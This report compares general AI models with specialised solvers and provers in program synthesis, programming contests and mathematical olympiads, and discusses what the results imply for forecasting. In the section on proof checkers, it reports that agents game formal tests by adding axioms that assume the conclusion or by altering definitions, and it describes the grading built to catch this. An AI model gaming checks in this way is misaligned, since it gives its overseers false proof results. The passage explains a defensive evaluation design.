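Which system did better depended on the kind of problem. GPT-3.5 beat cvc5 on integer arithmetic, by 54 to 43 out of 87, and on loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats), by 112 to 80 out of 138. It lost overall because cvc5 solved 292 of the 384 problems that involved manipulating the individual bits of numbers, while GPT-3.5 solved 137. The prompts also took a good deal of human effort. Li and colleagues asked for answers in the programming language Lisp, which worked better than asking for the solver's own notation, and told the model that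 a hundred grandmothers would die if it got the answer wrong. Such emotional prompting raised the rate of correct answers by 8% in their trials.

Combining the two approaches gave the best result, solving 488 problems, or 80%. When GPT-3.5 failed, the system counted how often each grammar rule appeared in its wrong answers and searched first among expressions that used the most common rules. The idea was that a wrong answer is often close to a right one.

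A newer paper, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026), covers four kinds of synthesis. For each, it compares a leading specialised solver with GPT-5 and with Qwen, a much smaller model whose weights are public. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, while Qwen could keep trying until time ran out.

| Task | Problems | Specialised solver | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that obey rules about behaviour over time | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
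| SyGuS | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
| Missing conditions in distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions on lists and trees | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 overtook cvc5 on SyGuS by the definition used here, but only narrowly. GPT-5 solved ten problems that cvc5 did not, and cvc5 solved four that GPT-5 did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The problems come from the tests that cvc5's developers use to check new versions, which probably favours cvc5. They are also public, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training. The SyGuS competition last took place in 2019, so there is no current tournament to settle which is better.

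The result for controllers is much clearer. The specialised solver produced 396 answers, and an independent checker confirmed 354 of them within its time limit. GPT-5 reached its output limit in 72 cases, and the checker ran out of time in another 41. Even if GPT-5 had been right in all of those cases, its total would have been 342. GPT-5's score also depended on notation. It solved only 150 problems when it had to write its answers in the solvers' competition format, and 145 of its answers in that format contained syntax errors.

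The specialised solvers are also faster. cvc5 took an average of 1.8 seconds per solved SyGuS problem and GPT-5 took 28.7, even though GPT-5 ran on far more powerful hardware. But GPT-5 cost only $2.62 for all 148 problems, which few users would mind. It dates from August 2025, and models from late 2026 might well get different results, especially for controllers.

When the model is small, specialised and general methods still work best together. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) used a version of Qwen to decide which continuation of a half-written program a symbolic solver should explore first. The solver abandons a partial program as soon as no continuation could be correct. For example, if a function has to insert a number into a list, the solver abandons any program that begins by returning an empty list whenever the input is empty. The combination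 solved 30 of 32 problems, compared with 22 for the best version without a language model and none for Qwen alone. Egolf and Tripakis were trying to extend what small public models can do, and did not compare their system with the leading general models. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches differently, by having coding agents write the solver itself.

### AlphaCode

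Contest problems are harder to specify and easier to check. A contestant has to work out from an English description what the program should do, find an algorithm that is fast enough, and write it without mistakes. The first system to do this about as well as an ordinary human entrant was DeepMind's AlphaCode, which Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, built in five stages:

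1. They trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code.
2. They trained it further on contest problems with correct and incorrect solutions. Without this stage the model could solve very few contest problems.
3. For each new problem the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make the programs more varied, the system attached random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem.
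4. The system ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total.
5. A second model invented further test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on these inputs, and submitted one program from each group, largest group first, up to ten in all.

Grouping works because a program can be wrong in many ways, whereas correct programs behave alike and so tend to form large groups.

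AlphaCode finished on average 54% of the way down the field in ten contests on the website Codeforces. Its estimated rating was 1238, on a scale much like chess ratings. Generating many candidate programs contributed a lot to this result. AlphaCode solved 21% of a set of held-back problems with a thousand programs per problem and 34% with a million, with ten submissions per problem in both cases. A human contestant writes only a handful of programs per problem, so AlphaCode was making up for weak reasoning with many more guesses.

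AlphaCode's training data and search were both specialised for solving programming problems. General models caught up with it in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, had a Codeforces rating of 1258, and its successor o1 reached 1673. The comparison is rough because the contests and the rating estimates were different. It is still a fairly clean example of general models overtaking a specialised system, since they had different weights and developers, and o1 did not need a million attempts as AlphaCode did.

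### o1-ioi

OpenAI then turned o1 into a specialist for the 2024 informatics olympiad (IOI). It resumed reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, the C++ language and the olympiad's answer format. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. Olympiad problems consist of subtasks, which are easier versions of the full problem worth part of the points, and the procedure exploits this:

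1. Engineers prepared a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and others to check whether those inputs obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept 256 inputs that at least three quarters of the checkers accepted.
4. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of those inputs.
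5. It scored each group using a learned estimate of program quality, with deductions for errors, for failing the public examples and for earlier submissions from the same group. Engineers tuned the size of the deductions by simulating earlier olympiads.
6. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it used that solution to reject candidates for harder subtasks that gave different answers on the easy inputs.

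The table gives the results from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. OpenAI obtained the Codeforces ratings by simulating past contests. Only o1-ioi competed live in the olympiad.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score (of 600) | IOI submissions allowed per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156 (random choice of programs) | 50 |
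| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | – | – |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 | 50 |
| o1-ioi, no selection needed | – | 362.14 | 10,000 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 | 50 |

Specialisation raised o1's Codeforces rating by 541 points. The extra training added 134 points. More than half of the gain, 285 points, came from the simple step of discarding programs that failed the public examples, and the rest of the elaborate procedure added 122.

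o1-ioi scored 213 points at the olympiad, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. A gold medal required about 360 points, and o1-ioi would have earned one with 10,000 submissions per problem. The model had therefore written good enough programs, but the system failed to select them.

### How much of o3's gain came from generality

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes, on good evidence, that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace strategies that people design for a particular contest. OpenAI gave o3 the original problem statement, without dividing it into subtasks, and sampled 1,024 programs per problem, compared with 10,000 per subtask for o1-ioi. It then submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had used the most computation, a rule that requires no knowledge of olympiads.

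The way o3 checked its work also supports the conclusion. On some problems, o3 wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, ran both programs on small random inputs and compared the results. OpenAI's engineers had built much the same idea into o1-ioi's procedure through test inputs, but OpenAI reports that o3's habit emerged from training. The habit is useful well beyond contests, since professional programmers check their work in the same way.

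This result does not show that o3 won because it was general. OpenAI trained o3 with considerably more reinforcement learning than o1, and some of that training was presumably on programming problems, though the paper does not state how much. The version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems was also later than the one tested on Codeforces and had more recent training data. OpenAI therefore compared a specialised version of an older model with an unspecialised version of a stronger one. To isolate the effect of specialisation, it would have had to give o3 the same contest training and selection procedure that it gave o1. That specialised o3 might have beaten the unspecialised one comfortably.

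OpenAI's o3 also used a harness. It chose about one program in twenty to submit, and the olympiad counts the best result on each subtask, which rewards submitting many different programs. OpenAI does not report a score for o3 with a single submission.

None of the 510 rating points between o1-ioi and o3 can therefore be credited to breadth itself. The experiment does show that a better-trained model no longer needed one particular piece of human engineering, o1-ioi's procedure. This matters for forecasting because, if every new field required its own version of that procedure, AI would spread only as fast as engineers could write them. But the experiment doesn't show how much domain training a new field would need.

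### From silver to perfect scores

Later contest results partly answer the objection about repeated attempts. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. According to company statements collected by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI entered several general reasoning models together, trained none of them specifically for the ICPC and used no purpose-built harness. GPT-5 found correct answers to 11 problems. An experimental model chose which answers to submit and solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission. The models could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems.

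OpenAI claimed only that its system was not trained for the ICPC, which is weaker than claiming that it was not trained on contest problems. ICPC problems resemble those of many other contests, so training on those could prepare a model thoroughly without any ICPC material. Even so, a model now chose among the candidate programs, the step that had kept o1-ioi from winning a gold medal.

Independent tests from the same year showed weaker results. Zheng et al. (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, found that the best model without tools solved none of their hard problems on its first attempt. Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveOIBench*, assembled 403 problems from 72 official olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025, along with the organisers' tests and the results of human contestants. GPT-5 outperformed 82% of the contestants on average and would have won gold in half of the contests.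 However, Zou and colleagues drew eight programs per problem and counted the one that scored highest on the official tests. Contestants cannot choose this way, so GPT-5's result for a single attempt is lower. By contrast, OpenAI's system at the 2025 IOI ranked sixth among 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The difference between an ordinary GPT-5 with eight tries and the company's own entry gives some idea of how much extra computation and unreleased models improved results at the time.

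Ordinary released models have since closed that gap. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) covers 18 problems from three olympiads, and by October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both fully solved all of them. The models worked inside a general-purpose coding agent, where they could compile and test programs but had no internet access. They submitted one program per problem and received no score until they had finished. The 2026 problems came out after these models were trained, so the models cannot have memorised them. Two years earlier, o3 had needed 50 submissions per problem to earn 66% of the points.

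Test-time compute still matters. In Vals AI's set-up, an average test took GPT-6 Astra half an hour and cost $6.50, and the model presumably used much of that time to reason and check its own programs. But it now allocates the compute itself, without a procedure that engineers designed for olympiads.

### The AtCoder finals

The Japanese website AtCoder holds an annual final in Tokyo for 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. In the algorithm division, contestants solve problems with exact answers, like those of the olympiads. In the heuristic division, they write programs for an optimisation problem, such as planning production in a factory, that has no known perfect solution, and are ranked by how good their programs' solutions are.

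In 2025 an OpenAI model led the AtCoder heuristics world final for most of its ten hours and finished second. Przemysław Dębiak won with a score 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). It is unclear whether the entrant counts as a general model. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls it "specially adapted", while The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI had not revealed which model it used.

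That December, ALE-Agent, a purpose-built harness from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest. It had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro write many programs in parallel, summarised what had worked and used the lessons in the next round. The agent beat 804 people in four hours, making 4,773 calls to the two models at a total cost of about $1,300. The problem's author had expected language models to struggle with it. He judged afterwards that people still reasoned more accurately about part of the problem, and that the agent had won by trying far more variations. The win also overstates the agent's strength, because its rating across all its contests would put it 66th among active human competitors.

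OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder final in July 2026. Contestants in the heuristic division worked on a single problem over two days. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had picked a problem they thought would suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's result. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking depended on inputs that no contestant had seen, so tuning a program to the visible test cases would have helped little.

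OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300. A year before, OpenAI's models had been too weak to enter that division. The Decoder reports that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computation, and that it needed about three hours for one of the hardest problems. OpenAI sponsored the event. There is no public figure for how much computation its entries used, which limits any claim about efficiency. This does little to weaken the claim about ability, since the problems were new and people had the same amount of time.

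### From contests to ordinary software

Contest problems are short, fully specified and automatically judged. Working programmers spend much of their time on large existing codebases and vague customer requests. A model could therefore win every contest and still be of little use in a software company. The evidence is less direct than one would like, but it suggests that this did not happen.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes two tests of more practical work. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, requires a model to fix 500 real problems reported in open-source projects. The table compares each gain on SWE-bench Verified with the gain in Codeforces rating between the same two models.

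| Step | Gain in Codeforces rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 450 | 8.1 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 415 | 8.6 |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 22.8 |

From GPT-4o to o1-preview, and again from o1-preview to o1, the score on SWE-bench rose by about one percentage point for every 50 points gained on Codeforces. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects, fits this pattern less well. The share of projects completed at the first attempt rose by 10 percentage points from GPT-4o to o1-preview but by only 3 from o1-preview to o1, although the two gains on Codeforces were similar.

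Three steps by one company cannot establish that skill at contests carries over to software engineering. OpenAI may have trained each model on both kinds of work, in which case the scores would rise together even if training on one did not help with the other. Running o1-ioi on SWE-bench would have been informative, because it had the same starting point as o1 plus additional contest training, so any improvement over o1 would have come from that training. OpenAI did not publish such a result. A forecaster can conclude that the methods that produced champion-level contest models also produced models that were better at software engineering, but should not assume that further gains in contests will cause gains in software engineering.

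Further gains in contests will be hard to see now that models score 100% on the olympiad and beat every finalist at AtCoder. Longer, messier tasks now separate models better, which is one reason to follow the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that models can complete.

The heuristic finals may be the best contest evidence about paid work, because companies face similar problems in logistics and scheduling, and a better solution saves money directly. But somebody has already turned the business problem into a precise scoring rule. In formal synthesis, much work can remain even when the specification is perfect. Egolf and Tripakis' system found 30 programs, each a single function. An automatic prover could confirm 17 of them, and people had to complete the proofs for the other 13.

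## Theorem proving and mathematical olympiads

A program that passes all its test cases may still be wrong, whereas a correct proof covers every case. Researchers now use three kinds of system to find proofs. The systems differ in their input and in how their answers can be verified.

| Kind of prover | Takes in | Produces | What guarantees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation provers, such as Vampire and E | Axioms and a conjecture as logical formulas | A derivation of a contradiction | Fixed rules of inference, which a second program can recheck |
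| Learned formal provers, such as AlphaProof and Seed-Prover | A statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics | A proof in Lean | Lean's proof checker |
| General models | A problem in ordinary English | A proof in prose | Nothing automatic: people or other models have to grade it |

In 2024 a pair of specialised systems achieved the best machine result to that point at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. General models matched the best specialised provers in 2025, and in 2026 a general model earned full marks without any tools. OpenAI then published an unreleased model's work on hundreds of open mathematical problems.

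### Saturation provers and their championship

A saturation prover works by contradiction. It adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and derives consequences from the combined set. If it reaches a contradiction, the conjecture follows from the axioms.

Suppose the axioms describe a multiplication in which brackets can move freely, multiplying by an element e changes nothing, and every element times itself gives e. The conjecture is that xy = yx for all x and y. The prover assumes that there are some a and b with ab ≠ ba, and one successful derivation goes as follows:

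1. The product x(xy) equals (xx)y, and xx = e, so x(xy) = y.
2. The element xy times itself also gives e. Moving the brackets turns this into x(y(xy)) = e.
3. Multiplying both sides on the left by x gives y(xy) = x, because step 1 simplifies the left side.
4. Multiplying on the left by y gives xy = yx, again by step 1.
5. This contradicts ab ≠ ba, so the conjecture is true.

A person can follow these steps in a minute, but a prover has to find them among thousands of other valid consequences, most of which don't contribute to the proof. Much of the engineering in Vampire and E therefore goes into choosing which formulas to combine next and which to discard.

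These provers compete every year at CASC, the CADE ATP System Competition. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* describes it as the world championship for fully automatic provers in classical logic. It measures how many problems each system solves within a time limit, and how quickly. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire won every division in July 2026 for the second year running. TU Wien leads Vampire's development.

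Vampire's CASC wins came against other automated provers, so they do not show whether a general model could beat it. A fair test would give the general model CASC's problems under CASC's time limits. Vampire may well stay ahead where speed matters, since cvc5 was much faster than GPT-5 at formal synthesis, but this is a guess based on a result from a related field.

Saturation provers are poorly suited to olympiad problems. Many of these problems require an answer as well as a proof, and many proofs depend on induction or an ingenious construction. These requirements make the search much larger. The specialised systems that did well at olympiads were trained to direct their search towards promising steps.

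### How AlphaProof learned to write Lean

Lean displays the goal that the user still has to prove, and the user applies commands called tactics that replace it with simpler goals. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even, the user first applies a tactic that unpacks the assumptions into a = r + r and b = s + s. The goal is now to find some t with a + b = t + t. The user supplies t = r + s, and an algebra tactic proves the resulting equation. Lean then passes the finished proof to its kernel, the small program that checks it.

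For a neural network this is rather like a board game, with legal moves and a definite result. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, present Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a system on the model of AlphaZero. The main obstacle was a shortage of games to play, since people had translated very few problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains how DeepMind got round this, and the training went roughly as follows:

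1. DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate mathematics from English into Lean. Starting from about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, it built up a stock of about 80 million formal statements.
2. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, using a network to guide its search as AlphaZero did, but with tactics in place of moves.
3. The kernel checked the results, and the network learned from the proofs that passed.

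The translations did not all have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof could prove or refute and learn from.

For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof needed a further stage, test-time reinforcement learning. It generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on them along with the original. Mathematicians do something similar when they try an easier case first, but AlphaProof's training changed its weights, so the network that eventually found the proof was specialised for a single problem, more narrowly than anything in the chess programs.

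A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problems. Its language model proposes extra points and lines, and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, a silver-medal standard. Each problem is worth seven points, so they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. They solved neither combinatorics problem. The comparison with human medallists overstates the systems' performance, because people had translated the problems into formal language beforehand and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three.

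### Gold in prose

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points with models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in English. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Wei also said that OpenAI had not used a narrow, task-specific method. The round-up *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* treats that claim as the most impressive part of the result.

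Olympiad coordinators officially graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI announced its result without taking part in that grading. The organisers had earlier invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of the contest. According to Willison, the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

The two entries were not equally general. Google's researchers had built a set of olympiad benchmarks, one of which graded written proofs, and they say these played a crucial part in winning the gold. Google also gave its model, Gemini Deep Think, a collection of good solutions and some advice on approaching IMO problems. This was still domain-specific work, though a modest amount compared with AlphaProof's.

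The public also could not have reproduced either result with an ordinary subscription. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contests, found that the released models it tried scored below 40% on the same olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that none of them solved the first problem, the easiest one for people. Both companies' models solved it, but neither company's model found even the right final answer to the sixth problem, which needs real creativity.

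Specialised formal systems had also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines informal reasoning with a model trained to search for Lean proofs, as another gold-level performer at the 2025 olympiad. Gold that year required 35 points, so under the strict definition of an overtaking, the general models had only tied. However, they met much stricter conditions, since they didn't need anyone to translate the problems and finished within contest time.

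### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced scores of 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants managed this, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their proofs within a time limit. The organisers graded the proofs.

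钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes Huawei's entry as an agent that the company had optimised for competitions, and expressly not as a general model. It turned each problem into a formal representation and used outside tools for symbolic calculation and for drawing geometric figures. Its perfect score of 42 is not in doubt, since 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes a congratulatory message from the president of the IMO.

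RedNote's result came from a more specialised system than was first reported. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited the score to dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in the company's new family. The company later explained that it had used a branch of that model inside a purpose-built harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, therefore warns against crediting the score to the model that the public can download.

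The best evidence about a general model on its own comes from Anthropic, which gave the same six problems to Claude Opus 5 without tools or a harness. The model wrote four proofs for each problem. A panel of three language models judged all 24 correct, and human experts gave full marks, 42 in total, to the one proof per problem that Anthropic had chosen in advance. The olympiad's own graders were not involved. People also use the model for programming and office work, and its score is hard to attribute to a specialised harness, though mathematical training data could still explain much of it.

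Human grading matters because models are not always good judges of proofs. NVIDIA officially entered the olympiad with three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model and published nearly everything about the attempt. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. Two separate panels of model graders had scored it at about 32. The whole difference came from two proofs that the model graders had credited but the official graders gave only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share, so adding more model graders might not have helped.

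NVIDIA's entry was about half specialised. One of its three models was the ordinary public version. The company had trained the second on nearly 415,000 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, and the third by reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems. The harness began with 384 attempts at each problem and collected 16 verdicts on each attempt. If no attempt received unanimous approval, it revised the best ones, for up to eight rounds. All six submitted proofs were ready within the first 100 minutes of contest time.

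| System | Year | Points | Work specific to mathematics or the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 | Networks trained only for mathematics, human translation, days of practice on variants |
| OpenAI experimental model | 2025 | 35 | No narrow method, according to OpenAI |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 | Olympiad benchmarks, sample solutions and advice |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra system | 2026 | 30 | Two proof-trained versions and a large search |
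| Huawei agent | 2026 | 42 | Agent optimised for contests, with mathematical tools |
| RedNote system | 2026 | 42 | Branch of a general model in a purpose-built harness, with tools |
| Claude Opus 5 (unofficial) | 2026 | 42 | No tools or harness; training data unknown |

General models can also include specialist training. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M3 model separately to write, check and repair proofs, then merged the three skills into the single model it released. With heavy search added, M3 scored 35 points on the 2025 problems. M3 is a general model by the definition used here, but its proofs are partly the result of proof-specific work.

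The harness appears to matter less as models improve. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested models on the 2026 problems, first in their providers' own coding agents and then in a common harness. The common harness raised the score of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, from 20.7 points to 32.0. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0, and Claude Fable 5 scored the full 42 both times. This pattern is partly a ceiling effect, since Claude Fable 5 had no room to improve. But the weaker models clearly relied on the common harness for work that the strongest could do without it.

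### Coding agents as formal provers

General models now also compete in Lean, where AlphaProof's successors had the lead. The Putnam competition sets 12 problems a year for North American undergraduates. On the 2025 paper, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialised model, proved 11 of them in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent both proved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent is essentially a general coding agent, Claude Code, with a set of tools for working in Lean. Its result shows that a team no longer needs to train its own prover to compete. A one-problem margin is too small to establish which approach is stronger, particularly as the systems did not have equal amounts of computation.

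Lean is a programming language, which probably explains much of the change. An agent that has learned to write code, read error messages and try again can work on a proof in the same way. The skill seems to carry over from software, although Lean files in the training data must help too.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which general models solve problems, then review and revise their solutions over several sessions. The workflow proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam papers, and 251 of 304 problems in Lean-Eval, another Lean test. The official Lean-Eval result for GPT-5.6 was 112. The workflow also reached the 2026 gold thresholds in the physics, chemistry and informatics olympiads. Because it works in four subjects, it is far less specialised than o1-ioi's selection procedure.

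Specialised provers are still in use. *AIProver* (2026) packages one as a tool for general agents. Claude Code or Codex reads the mathematics, plans the proof and breaks it into parts. Instead of searching for proofs itself, it hands each part to a model trained specially to write Lean, then judges whether the returned Lean files mean the same thing as the original text.

### Why the proof checker stays

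A language model can grade a proof, but NVIDIA found that it may accept a bad one. Lean's kernel does a far narrower job, and more intelligence would not make it better at it. It applies a fixed set of rules to each step, so a persuasive argument has no effect and the same file always gets the same result. The program is also small enough for people to inspect in full.

The kernel is also useful because agents cheat. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics, gives this as the reason for its elaborate grading. An agent could, for instance, add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or change a definition until the theorem becomes trivial. The test therefore copies only the agent's proof files into a fresh workspace. A program named Comparator confirms that the theorem's wording and the key definitions have not changed and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A second, independently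 written kernel repeats the check.

None of this establishes that the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one they had in mind, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it. *Magenta* (2026), a system that tackled the 2026 olympiad through Lean, adds a final judge that compares the formal proof with the original problem and the informal reasoning. That comparison requires understanding both texts, so no simple program can do it, and its verdict is less certain than the kernel's. For a long theorem, an expert may need far less time to read the statement than the proof, which accounts for most of the time saved.

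### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. That rate would be low at an olympiad, but researchers working on these problems had not solved them.

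Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about the same, the whole exercise cost roughly $400,000 to $4 million.

One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had not been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width before. The proof fills 199 pages, but the formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for it to differ from the intended claim. OpenAI did not obtain this result by its usual procedure, and the result probably took much more than three hours of computation.

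Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known the corresponding fact about whole numbers since 1970. The proof relies on two other new papers from the same release, and an error in either would undermine it.

About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, and 14 others needed corrections, which is normal for mathematics at this level. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on computer science, combinatorics and logic, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Referees would need years to read all the results without Lean proofs, so Lean has become more valuable as general models have improved.

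Most of the 372 results prove or disprove a general claim by argument. Only 78 are counterexamples, which are weaker evidence of reasoning because a computer can sometimes find one by trying many candidates.

OpenAI chose both the problems and the results it published, and it released prompts for only ten of them. The First Proof project, which mathematicians run, avoids this difficulty. Nature describes its second round, in June 2026, as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) sets out the third round, for which mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published. The organisers ran each system themselves and allowed one attempt per problem. About 30 referees then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. All five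 systems ran on general models, most of them with a harness, and none relied on a prover trained for mathematics alone.

### The olympiad forecasts

In February 2022 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, published probabilities that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance and wanted a prediction on which their views differed. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the 2025 olympiad could win gold. Yudkowsky gave a more than 16% chance that an AI could do so by the end of 2025.

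Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later worried about the difference between the two deadlines, but the models of July 2025 met both. The terms of the bet came from the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for formal proofs and an open-source system. Neither gold-winning model met those conditions, but Yudkowsky had declined to predict anything about open-sourcing, and Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

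Yudkowsky was therefore closer, but the result is only weak evidence about the wider dispute. He had given the event a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, so someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should afterwards favour Yudkowsky's view at odds of two to one, or 67% to 33%. Both had considered the event unlikely. The result also doesn't settle whether AI advances in jumps, because either forecaster could have reconciled the machines' rise from 28 to 35 points in a year with his own view.

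Christiano's second prediction fared better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest unless it was algebra and the third was combinatorics, in which case he counted the third. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants managed, but not the third. In 2025 the sixth problem counted as the hardest, and neither gold-winning model solved it.

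Christiano also wrote in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That was a large update for one contest, and he did not distinguish between a general model and a system like AlphaProof. A gold medal for a prover that could only write Lean would have justified a smaller update. Other forecasters have since changed their minds because of AI's results in mathematics, though more because of the research results than the olympiad.

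### From olympiad problems to open ones

An olympiad score has two weaknesses as evidence of general capability. The problems have short solutions that the problem setters already know and that use a fairly stable set of techniques. A developer can also train a model on tens of thousands of similar problems, as NVIDIA did, and some of the resulting skill may be useful only in contests.

Open problems largely remove the risk that a model has memorised the solution, since nobody had found one, although the model may have read all the ideas it needed. They also test whether contest skill extends to harder work. Within fifteen months of the first gold medals, a model had produced new results in number theory, computational complexity and combinatorics. This suggests that the gains of 2025 did not consist mainly of olympiad technique, because models relying on it should have stalled on problems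 that need 60 or 200 pages of argument in fields that no school contest covers.

Domain training remains a serious rival explanation. OpenAI's model may have had an enormous amount of practice in mathematics, and few subjects offer so many problems that can be checked so reliably. A sceptical forecaster could reasonably attribute the research results to very large investment in one very large domain. The results would then support shorter forecasts for software and chip design, where work is also easy to check, but only slightly shorter ones for managing a building site.

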